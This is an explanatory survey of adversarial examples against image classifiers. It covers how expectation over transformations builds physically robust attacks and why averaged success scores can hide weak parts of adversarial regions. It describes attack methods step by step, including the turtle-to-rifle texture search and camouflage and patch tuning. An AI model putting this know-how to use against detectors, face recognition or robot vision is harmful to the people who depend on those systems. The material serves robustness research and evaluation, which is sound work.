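# How evenly robust are adversarial regions, and how far can expectation-over-transformations estimates be trusted?

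## What is an adversarial region, and why does its robustness matter?

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which use the pixel values to compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, or a label the attacker chose. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. The alteration can be too small to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifting the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

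We can picture every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries where two labels tie for the highest score. An attacker starts from a correctly labelled image and looks for a small change that moves it across a boundary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which may produce any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier and sometimes trivial. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels, such an attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

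Researchers commonly measure the distance between two images in two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit on L∞ allows a small change to every pixel, while a limit on L2 allows either a large change concentrated in one spot or a small change spread over many pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

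A toy classifier labels grey images of 28 by 28 pixels as "cat" or "dog". It multiplies the brightness of each of the 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight, which is +0.01 for half of them and −0.01 for the rest. It then adds up the products and a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If an image with brightness values between 0.2 and 0.8 scores +0.5, an attacker can change the answer to "dog" by darkening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightening every other pixel by 0.1. This lowers the total by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784, to −0.284. The change measures 0.1 in L∞ and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in L2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the total by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to argue that many tiny, coordinated changes add up in high dimensions,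 and that real networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to them.

The altered image's total is 0.284 below zero, so by the same sums every pixel can move a further 0.036, up or down, and the image will still be labelled "dog". The image therefore sits inside a hyperbox (a box in many dimensions, with a lower and an upper bound for each) where every image is labelled "dog", and this hyperbox is an adversarial region.

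### Why one input is not enough

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial region as a connected region around an adversarial example in which all points fool the classifier in a similar way. Sampling cannot establish that every point does so, so in practice the term also covers connected sets in which nearly all points are adversarial. The region is easy to compute for the toy classifier, but for a deep network, its size and the proportion of its points that are adversarial must be estimated by experiment. Early sceptics suspected that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search could find.

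Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this by adding random noise. For each of three classifiers, they made 125 adversarial images, added noise to each one 100 times at every noise level, and recorded whether its label changed. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the distortion used to make the adversarial images before it moved them completely out of the adversarial region. The adversarial images were therefore not isolated, although the correctly labelled originals withstood noise far better. When the noise was as strong as the original distortion, nearly every image in the ImageNet tests either kept its label in almost all of its 100 trials or lost it in almost all of them. An average over these images therefore mostly reflects how many kept their labels, and is a poor guide to the robustness of any single image.

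The size of an adversarial region matters because attackers rarely feed pixels directly to a classifier. Websites resize and compress uploads, people crop pictures and take screenshots, and photographing an image changes its angle, distance and lighting and adds noise. Each step moves the image to another point in pixel space, so an attack that works only at the original point fails.

Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly head-on, cropped the photos automatically and ran the classifier again. Their "destruction rate" is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after this treatment. The table gives their results for three attacks that could change each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack.

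| Attack | Classifier's accuracy before printing | Accuracy on the photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative (many small steps) | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class (many small steps, targeted) | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The targeted attack was the most effective of the three on the digital files and the least effective on paper. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence, the destruction rate for the iterative methods rose, to 60.0% for the basic version and 87.5% for the targeted one. They explain the rise by saying that these methods reach high confidence through fine adjustments to exact pixel values, which printing and photography wipe out. How well an unaltered adversarial image works is thus a poor guide to the robustness of the region around it.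 The regions also extend further in some directions than in others. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 20% of the examples from any method, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

Distance has a similar effect. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed printed stop signs altered to defeat a detector. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate was 32% at half a metre and 86% at a metre and a half. When they attacked a traffic-sign classifier with the fast method, the rate instead fell from 70% at the shorter distance to 22% at the longer. They asked whether anyone could build an example that stays adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such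 examples with expectation over transformations (EOT), a method that optimises an attack's average success over random transformations.

Later work also shows that processing an image can weaken an attack and that the attacker can partly compensate. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on models that steer robots from camera images. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Building the compression into the search raised it to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression. Processing can also cause errors without an attacker. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), JPEG compression alone lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 80.1% to 66.3%. A wrong label on a transformed image is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than it looks, unless the test is for one chosen target label.

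### Pixel space and transformation-parameter space

An adversarial region can lie in either of two spaces, and the choice of space determines which tests are feasible. In pixel space, each pixel value is a dimension, so an image from MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has 784 dimensions, and an input to the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle probed has 146,523. The hyperbox of "dogs" above is a region in pixel space.

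In transformation-parameter space, the dimensions are the few numbers that specify a transformation, such as angle, scale and shear. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) works in both spaces. One of its geometric tests rotates an MNIST digit by up to 10 degrees either way, scales it up or down by up to 15%, and shears it slightly. Three numbers specify each transformation, so the region is a three-dimensional box. Each point p in the box represents an image T(x, p), which is the digit x transformed with parameters p. The region is adversarial if the classifier gives T(x, p) the attacker's label for every p in the box.

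A grid with 20 steps along each axis covers a three-dimensional box with 8,000 images, which a computer can classify quickly. The grid leaves gaps between its points, but it gives a fair picture of where an attack works and where it fails. The same grid over 784 pixels would need about 10^1020 images, so no sample in pixel space comes close to covering the region.

Studies also differ in what the attacker changes. In the geometric tests of Dimitrov and colleagues, the attacker only transforms the image, and some combination of turning, stretching and shearing is enough to make the network misread an otherwise unaltered digit. Athalye and colleagues alter an image's pixels or an object's colouring, and the transformations happen afterwards. In both cases the region consists of the parameter settings at which the classifier gives the wrong answer.

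### Two meanings of "robust"

Robustness can describe either a classifier or an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner define a network's robustness by how hard it is to find adversarial examples close to the original input. Athalye and colleagues call an adversarial example robust if it stays adversarial over a whole distribution of transformations, and Panebianco (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, likewise treats robustness to compression as a property of the adversarial example. Robustness in this second sense makes the classifier easier to attack. One adversarial input within the distance limit disproves the claim that a classifier is robust there, while disproving the claim that a region is adversarial throughout takes one correctly labelled input from that region.

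Questions about evenness and averages concern the robustness of the adversarial example. Overstating that robustness makes the attack look stronger than it is, and Dimitrov and colleagues make this complaint about regions with high EOT scores. A defender who trusts such a score may sacrifice accuracy or spend money to stop an attack that a slight turn of the camera would have defeated.

Sometimes the mistake harms the person who made the alteration. *MIRAGE* (2026) presents a way to alter personal photographs so that commercial image editors refuse to edit them. The photo's owner needs the alteration to survive ordinary processing, and in most cases it did. The worst result was a 72% refusal rate from GPT-Image, an OpenAI model, after the kind of crop that social media previews apply. The owner could not tell from an average over all types of processing that cropping was the weak spot.

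### Verifiers and randomised smoothing

A verifier is a program that proves a statement about a network's output for every input in a set. Many verifiers start from a hyperbox of inputs and work through the network layer by layer, computing bounds that enclose every possible output of each layer. To prove that a hyperbox is adversarial, the verifier needs a lower bound above zero on the margin by which the attacker's label beats every other label. A bound below zero is inconclusive because it may be loose. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two terms as independent. This looseness builds up over the layers. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that a box drawn around a ball in n dimensions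 reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does, or 28 times as far for 784 pixels. Their tighter bounds raised verified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the correct label holds, by 17% to 57.5% on five small networks. Exact verifiers avoid loose bounds by searching the network's behaviour exhaustively, but Cohen and colleagues found in 2019 that none had scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

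Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of an old one. To label an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise (random changes that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to every pixel of each copy, runs the old classifier on them all and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the winning label has probability at least pA under the noise, and no other label has more than pB, then the winner stays the same for every image within an L2 distance of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a split of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64; with 99% to 1% it is 1.16. Because pA and pB are estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds only with a high chosen probability. It also applies only to the vote, so with a 90% to 10% split the old classifier may still mislabel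 a tenth of the noisy copies. An isolated adversarial point has no effect on the vote, so an attacker needs an adversarial region broad enough to contain most of the noisy copies.

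## How does expectation over transformations work, and what does its score report?

An ordinary targeted attack adjusts the pixels of an image x to raise the classifier's probability for a target label y, while keeping the altered image x′ close to x. Athalye and colleagues extended this search to account for transformations of x′ before it reaches the classifier. In their method, expectation over transformations (EOT), the attacker describes the likely transformations as a probability distribution T, then looks for the x′ that does best on average over T.

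### The objective and one step of the search

The search maximises this quantity over x′:

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here t is one random draw from T, such as a rotation by 11 degrees with a slight darkening, and t(x′) is the image the classifier receives. P(y | t(x′)) is the classifier's probability for the target label, and E is the average over all transformations, each weighted by its probability. The last term is a penalty for visible change, and λ sets its weight. LAB is a colour space in which straight-line distance roughly matches the difference people see. The penalty compares the altered and original images after the transformation, so a change to the back of an object adds no penalty in a view of its front.

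For flat images, T combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, small changes of brightness, added noise, and any shift that kept the picture in the frame. For solid objects, x is the texture, meaning the colour pattern on the surface, and t renders the object in some pose. Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer so that each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. In matrix form this is Mx + b, which is easy to differentiate. One step of the search for a turtle that should pass for a rifle then runs as follows:

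1. The program assembles 40 random poses of the turtle. Computing new poses is slow, so it may reuse up to 32 from the previous step, but at least 8 are new.
2. For each pose, the renderer works out which points of the texture land on which pixels. This gives M and b for that pose.
3. The classifier computes the log-probability of "rifle" for each rendering. The program subtracts λ times the LAB distance to a rendering of the original texture in the same pose.
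4. The program averages the 40 results and computes the gradient of that average, which gives the effect of a small change in each texture value.
5. It moves the texture a small way along the gradient and cuts off any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

The attacker needs full access to the classifier for step 4. Athalye and colleagues also name two cases in which the method must fail. The limit on visible change may be too tight for any robust example to exist, or T may be so broad that no example stays adversarial under it. For instance, a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value would erase any attack. Between these extremes, a broader distribution generally requires a more visible change.

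### Why a better average need not help every pose

Athalye and colleagues report success with a different quantity, which they call adversariality. This is the EOT score:

E_{t∼T} [ C(t(x′), y) ]

C is 1 if the classifier gives the transformed image the label y, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the probability that the example works under one random transformation from T. The fraction of successes over many fresh transformations, drawn after the search, estimates this probability.

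An attacker cannot use gradients to raise the score directly. C jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change to the pixels almost never alters the count. The search instead optimises the log-probability, which changes smoothly and has a useful gradient. The results table contains the score, which can fall even as the log-probability rises.

In a simple example without the penalty, a classifier has two labels and an object has four equally likely poses. At first the target label has probability 0.55 in every pose, so the score is 100% and the mean log-probability is −0.60. One search step then raises the probability to 0.95 in three poses and lowers it to 0.30 in the fourth. The mean log-probability improves to −0.34, but the score drops to 75% because the attack now fails in the fourth pose.

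The logarithm puts some limit on such trades. If the probability in the fourth pose had fallen to 0.01, the mean log-probability would have been −1.19, worse than at the start. An average of the plain probabilities lacks this limit and would have risen from 0.55 to 0.715. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) uses plain probabilities in its objective for adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. The choice between logarithms and plain probabilities therefore affects how readily a search sacrifices success in a difficult pose.

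Trade-offs between poses arise because all poses share one texture. If brightening a spot on the shell helps the attack in three views and hurts it equally in a fourth, the averaged gradient brightens the spot. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, identify this problem in vehicle camouflage, a texture covering a whole car to hide it from a detector. Gradients from different viewpoints can conflict and cancel out, while gradients from similar viewpoints overlap and inflate the update. They process the viewpoints with the highest loss first, then remove from each later gradient any part that overlaps with or opposes the earlier ones. They also spread the gradient from each visible texture point to its neighbours, because a distant view provides gradients for far fewer points than a close one. The full method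 raised attack success over earlier camouflage by 13.46% on average across distances and by 11.03% across angles.

Distance causes a similar conflict in robotics. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, used EOT to texture a mustard bottle so that a robot arm with a camera on its wrist would reach for the bottle instead of a soup can. The camera captures only coarse patterns from far away, but also fine detail up close. They note that optimising for all distances at once often weakens the attack, so they sampled mostly distant views at first and gradually moved to near ones.

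Fendley and colleagues measured the effect of widening T by optimising patches for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet labels over various ranges of rotation. They tested each patch on 512 images at angles from the full circle. Patches optimised over a wider range had a higher average success rate but a lower peak. They suggest that parts of a patch compete at particular angles, and that averaging over many angles favours patterns that are fairly good at all of them over patterns that are excellent at a few.

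Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured the gap between an attack's average success across transformations and its success under all of them. They attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and tested each altered image in six versions: unchanged, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, brightened or darkened, gamma-corrected (a non-linear change of brightness) and cropped. When they weighted the six versions equally, as EOT does, the attack on one classifier succeeded in 85.05% of all trials, but only 55.88% of the images fooled the classifier in all six versions.

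The 85% average does not determine what share of the images succeeded in all six versions. If failures had been independent across versions, about 38% of the images would have succeeded in all six. If failures had overlapped as much as possible, the share would have been 78%, the success rate for the horizontal flip, the hardest version.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the equal weights with weights that grow for whichever version currently has the highest loss. The share of images that worked in all six versions rose to 60.03%, while the average barely changed, at 85.65%. The attack became slightly weaker on the unchanged images and stronger on the flipped and cropped ones. On the other three classifiers, the share rose by between 5 and 7 percentage points. An attacker who needs images to work in every version can therefore do better than plain EOT, though only modestly in these tests.

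### What Athalye and colleagues measured

Athalye and colleagues attacked InceptionV3, a standard ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target labels. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set for the 2D tests. For the 3D tests, they used ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 targets each. They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between examples.

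| Test | Examples | Views of each | Target label (EOT score) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% (4.4%) | 0.9% |
| Rendered objects | 200 | 100 random poses | 83.4% (21.7%) | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

These results settled Lu and colleagues' question of whether an example could stay adversarial over most viewing conditions. Chance cannot explain the scores, because the unaltered images and objects received the target label in only 0.01% of trials. The classifier also labelled both unaltered prints correctly in every photograph.

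The results look even stronger if any wrong label counts as a success. By that count, the classifier mislabelled the turtle in 98% of the photographs and the baseball in 90%. Many of the wrong labels other than the target were close to it in meaning, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. This looser count is less convincing for the rendered objects, because the classifier mislabelled about 31% of the renderings even before the attack.

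Scores varied widely among the rendered objects, with a mean of 83.4% and a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Because no score can exceed 100%, some objects must have scored far below the mean. Athalye and colleagues describe the distribution as having a long left tail. They tried four values of λ for each object-target pair, looking for one that kept the score above 90% on 100 held-out transformations. The mean was below 90%, so some pairs never reached that mark.

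Both standard deviations describe how scores differ between examples, not how success varies over the poses of a single object. Suppose two objects each score 83%. One fails in about one pose in six, scattered all around it. The other fails every time it is approached from within one 60-degree arc and works from every other direction. Both would contribute equally to the mean and the standard deviation.

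The 96.4% for flat images and the 83.4% for rendered objects also come from different distributions of transformations. The flat images were rotated by at most 22.5 degrees, while the objects could take any orientation in space. An attacker can raise a score by choosing a narrower T, so a score means little without the ranges of the transformations in T.

### When does a high score mean that an attack works throughout?

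A score of 95% shows that an attack works throughout an adversarial region, with rare exceptions, only if success is spread evenly over the region, the sample was large enough, and the sampled transformations match those encountered in use. Each of these assumptions leads to a different error if it is false.

If success is uneven across a region, the region's average does not hold for each of its parts. Dimitrov and colleagues call a region empirically robust if its EOT score is at least 90%. They describe rough uniformity as the fundamental assumption behind such scores, but it often failed when they tested corner sub-regions. Success was also uneven in the vehicle camouflage simulations of *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026). For every method, it stayed relatively high at viewpoints towards the front, rear and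 roof of the car, which implies weaker results from the sides. An average over all angles would hide this difference.

Even a million random poses, enough to fix the EOT score to within a tenth of a percentage point, would not show where the failures occur, because the score averages all the results into one number. The data needed to locate the failures usually exist, since the program must choose an angle, a distance and a brightness before it can render a pose. A tester who saves these transformation parameters with each success or failure can sort the results by angle afterwards.

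Sampling error is the gap between the average over the sample and the true average over T. For a proportion p estimated from n independent draws, its typical size is √(p(1−p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many draws. At the mean scores of Athalye and colleagues, it is 0.6 percentage points for a flat image with 1,000 transformations and 3.7 points for an object with 100 poses. Sampling error therefore explains very little of the 21.7-point spread between objects.

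The average converges quickly, but random sampling can easily miss small pockets of failure. If an attack always fails in some 1% of the poses, 100 random draws will miss that pocket completely with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The tester would then have no sign of it, even after saving every sampled angle.

The formula also requires random draws. Athalye and colleagues say in a footnote that the viewpoints in their photographs came from walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and they decline to call them random. If the viewpoints had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 88% for the turtle's 82%, and from about 49% to 68% for the baseball's 59%. Without random sampling, these intervals are best read as a minimum for the uncertainty.

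Distribution mismatch is a difference between the transformations in the test and those in use. For example, a texture might work in 98% of side views and 40% of views from above. A test with 90% side views would give it a score of 92%, but a drone that sees the object from above 80% of the time would be fooled in only 52% of its views. More samples would not fix this, because the test's success rate for each group of views is already accurate and the error comes from weighting the two groups differently from how often the drone sees them.

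Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and they regard the true distribution of physical conditions as impossible to capture without a perfect model of everything involved. To approximate it for the printed objects, they widened T to include camera noise, lighting between half and double the normal strength, and errors in each colour channel, since their 3D printer's colours varied between prints. The turtle results suggest that a crude approximation can be good enough, but the baseball results are weaker, and two objects are too few to show how often the approach succeeds. Later physical tests give a broader picture.

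The effect of a mismatch between the transformations used in optimisation and those used in testing depends on the parameter. Fendley and colleagues found that patches did much worse when the test transformations were unrestricted and differed from those in the optimisation. Scale had the largest effect, with a steep drop in success once the patch was smaller than about 30% of the image's edge. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes did at large ones. Location mattered much less, and patches optimised at random positions lost little effectiveness wherever the attacker put them. A tester with a limited budget should therefore worry more about the range of distances than about the patch's position in the frame.

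In robotics, the attack itself can alter the distribution. Lee and colleagues textured a bottle to draw a robot arm towards it, so each change to the texture also changes the camera's next views. A fixed list of poses made before the attack would soon be out of date. Instead, they let the robot move for ten steps at a time under the current texture and optimised over the views it encountered.

### EOT in current attacks and toolkits

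EOT is still the usual method for attacks that must work when photographed. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), on face recognition, calls it the standard pipeline for physically realisable attacks. *TRAP* (2026) combines it with a model of how printing and photography distort colours to make patches against robot models that combine vision, language and action. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) applies random crops, rotations and brightness changes at each step of an attack on radar images.

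*CAAP* (2026) optimises a single patch against palmprint recognition, averaging over different palm images as well as capture conditions. The average may not reveal that the patch never works on a particular person or at a particular angle.

Most of these papers use EOT to build attacks, and a good method for building attacks is not necessarily a good way to measure them. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that EOT improves how attackers generate patches but does not by itself solve the problem of evaluating them. *AdvScene* instead keeps one finished patch fixed in a digital reconstruction of a real scene and changes the viewing conditions in a controlled way.

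Averaging over transformations has become routine because software libraries provide it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrapper that replaces a classifier's predictions and gradients with averages over a chosen number of random transformations. The toolbox's current version has separate modules for particular transformations. The centre-crop module, in *art.preprocessing.expectation_over_transformation*, has no default number of random samples per input, so the user must set it. According to *Less is more*, AutoAttack, a suite that runs several attacks in sequence, also includes EOT, but uses it to attack randomised defences by averaging over random draws.

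## Is robustness uniform within an adversarial region?

Robustness is not always uniform within an adversarial region. In the most direct test, Dimitrov and colleagues separately measured one small part of each of 24 adversarial regions with high EOT scores. In nine of the regions, the attack failed on every sample from that part.

### The corner test

Dimitrov and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network with 48,064 neurons using DiffAI, a method that uses a verifier's bounds during training. They chose DiffAI because normally trained networks were more sensitive to geometric changes. The test combined rotations of up to 10 degrees with slight scaling and shearing. The network labelled 95 of the first 100 MNIST test images correctly, and random sampling found transformations that made it mislabel 40 of these 95. For some images, different transformations led to different wrong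 labels, so there were 50 pairs of an image and a wrong label.

To find regions with high EOT scores, Dimitrov and colleagues kept the image fixed and searched for a range of transformations, the reverse of Athalye and colleagues' method, which searches for an image that works across a fixed range. Their program adjusted the lower and upper limits of angle, scale and shear to make the box defined by these six numbers as large as possible while keeping its EOT score high. It measured size by the logarithm of the volume, estimated the score from settings sampled inside the box, and used gradients to adjust each limit. The search produced 24 boxes that met their 90% threshold, with an average score of 95.5%.

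They then measured a smaller box inside each one, with sides 10% as long, in the corner nearest the original image (the point with no rotation, scaling or shear). If a box covered rotations from 4 to 10 degrees, for example, the smaller box would cover only 4 to 4.6 degrees, and the corresponding tenth of the other two ranges. Of the 24 smaller boxes, 14 scored below 50%, including the nine that scored 0%.

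If success were uniform, each corner would score about as high as its box. Dimitrov and colleagues do not report how many samples they drew from each corner, but sampling error cannot explain the gap. Even with 20 samples, a corner with a true success rate of 95.5% would score below 50% in fewer than one in a billion tests. A score of 0% is weaker evidence that the attack never works in that corner, because 100 samples without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

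The corner makes up only a thousandth of the box's volume, but it contains the mildest transformations. An attack that needs only a slight tilt is more impressive than one that needs a large tilt, because the digit looks more natural. If a box starts at 4 degrees but the attack only begins to work at 5, the box overstates the attack's strength.

### How far the result reaches

The test covers only 24 boxes. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of weak corners would run from about 39% to 76%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since several boxes may come from the same digit.

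Dimitrov and colleagues also chose the corner where they had most reason to expect weakness. They did not report scores for the box's centre or its other seven corners, so 14 out of 24 is the rate of weakness at that corner only. They conclude that a significant part of a region is commonly much less robust than the rest. The results do not show how far the weakness extends beyond the corner, so they support this conclusion only if "significant" refers to the corner's position near the original image.

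The search also tends to produce weak corners, because it favours larger boxes and accepts any box that scores at least 90%. A box that contains only adversarial settings can often grow by taking in a strip of settings that the network labels correctly, and still qualify. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from where the search placed the sides of the box.

Evidence from the same network supports this reading. For the same transformations, Dimitrov and colleagues used a verifier to shrink boxes until they could prove every remaining setting adversarial, and this worked for 44 of the 50 pairs. *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) estimates that these regions typically contain at least 10^77 distinct images. So this network does have large regions where every setting succeeds, and placing the boxes' sides better would have avoided many of the weak corners.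 Even so, you can't tell from a high EOT score which boxes have a dead corner.

The result does not transfer directly to the robust objects of Athalye and colleagues. They chose the range of transformations in advance, so no search could extend it to include correctly classified images. They also altered the image or texture before transforming it. A successful example usually fools the classifier without any transformation, and the untransformed image often lies in the middle of the range. Weak parts are then more likely at extreme angles or distances than near the untransformed image. The corner test gives a reason to look for these weak parts but does not measure them.

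As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the test on a larger or newer network. Recent work on the geometry of classifiers mostly studies the space around ordinary data. For example, *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates how much decision boundary runs close to the training images, and finds that more accurate convolutional networks have less of it. The corner test refutes the general assumption that a high-scoring region is roughly uniform, but no one has measured how often weak parts occur in other networks or under other transformations.

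### Why the weak part lies next to the original image

The network labels the original image correctly and most of the box wrongly, so a decision boundary must lie between them. The corner nearest the original image is the part of the box most likely to fall on the correct side of that boundary. How much of the corner does so depends on the angle at which the boundary cuts the box.

Suppose the box is a cube and a flat boundary cuts off 4.5% of its volume, so the cube's average score is 95.5% whatever the boundary's angle. If the boundary is parallel to one face, it cuts off a slab 4.5% as thick as the cube. The slab covers 45% of the corner sub-region, which therefore scores 55%. If the boundary instead cuts diagonally across the corner, it removes a pyramid. In a unit cube, a pyramid that meets the three edges at a distance h from the corner has volume h³/6, so h is about 0.65. The corner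 sub-region lies entirely inside this pyramid and scores 0%.

A single flat boundary can therefore explain the low corner scores, even if the region has no scattered holes. A diagonal boundary is also plausible for these transformations. If rotating, stretching and shearing each push a digit towards the same wrong label, more of one can make up for less of another. The attack would then fail first at the corner that combines the smallest amounts of all three.

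The boundary also tends to run close to natural images. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) estimated the distance from images to the nearest boundary throughout training, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. After an initial jump, the average distance shrank, even while accuracy was still improving. Mickisch and colleagues describe the boundary as close to a natural image in a few directions and further away in most. This explains why a tiny alteration by an attacker can change the label, while random noise of the same strength usually does not.

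They also found that images the network labelled wrongly were, on average, closer to the boundary than those it labelled correctly. The transformed digits in the corner test resemble these mislabelled images, since nobody altered their pixels to fool the network. If the same pattern holds for them, a small change would flip the label back at many points in these adversarial regions.

The "few" directions can still span a large space. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the direction with the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled 100 random directions in the space these span. The boundary usually stayed close between the chosen directions, and its distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions.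 In a minority of cases, it was much further away between two directions than along either of them. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so random noise lies mostly outside the space they span.

Images may lie this close to a class region because the region extends in so many dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers a set of images that a network treats as one class and that extends in 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Such a set fills nearly all of image space, so almost any image lies close to it. In a toy model that represents these sets as ellipsoids, the expected distance to a set falls steadily as the sets extend in more dimensions.

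High dimensions also affect where points lie within an adversarial region. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) models the adversarial points within a small ball around an image as a cap, like a slice off the side of an orange. The flat face of the cap is the boundary that a point must cross, along an adversarial direction, to become adversarial. In many dimensions, almost all of the cap's volume lies just behind that face. For 3,072 dimensions and a face halfway between the centre of the ball and its surface, half of the volume lies within 0.034% of the ball's radius from the face. A very small step towards the original image would therefore usually correct the label of a randomly chosen point in the cap. Some points lie farther from the boundary, but an attacker has to search for them.

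### What random noise reveals about a region

Tabacof and Valle used noise to show that adversarial images are not isolated points, but their results also show large differences between cases. They warn that their main graph, which pools all the images at each noise level, is "heavily averaged". The ImageNet cases came from five photographs in each of five classes, with five target labels for each photograph. When they plotted the cases separately, some images lost their adversarial label under weak noise, while others kept it at almost every strength. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the original distortion.

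The pattern also depended on the data and the classifier. The decline was much smoother on MNIST, without the all-or-nothing split seen on ImageNet. More MNIST images kept their adversarial label in some noise draws and lost it in others at the same noise level. Weak noise restored the correct label more often for a linear MNIST classifier than for a convolutional network. But under the strongest noise, more of the linear classifier's images were still adversarial, so the ranking of the two depends on the noise level.

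Tabacof and Valle also compared Gaussian noise with noise of about the same variance drawn from the pixel changes in the adversarial distortions themselves. The second kind included more extreme values. It changed more labels on ImageNet, but the two had similar effects on MNIST. A robustness score under random noise can therefore depend on the distribution of the noise as well as its strength.

Cases may differ partly because they involve different kinds of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which fool one network but rarely transfer to another. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful examples when the alterations were small. The paper suggests that testing whether examples survive random transformations could help tell the two kinds apart. An average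 over transformations would then be useful for comparing examples, even if it hid weak parts within each region.

Random noise is a poor way to find those weak parts. In n dimensions, noise of length r moves an image by only about r/√n along any one chosen direction. For the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle tested, this is 1/383 of the noise's length. An adversarial image can therefore keep its wrong label in every noisy draw and still lie close to the boundary in the direction of its original. Removing the attacker's distortion restores the correct label, but random noise of the same length may not.

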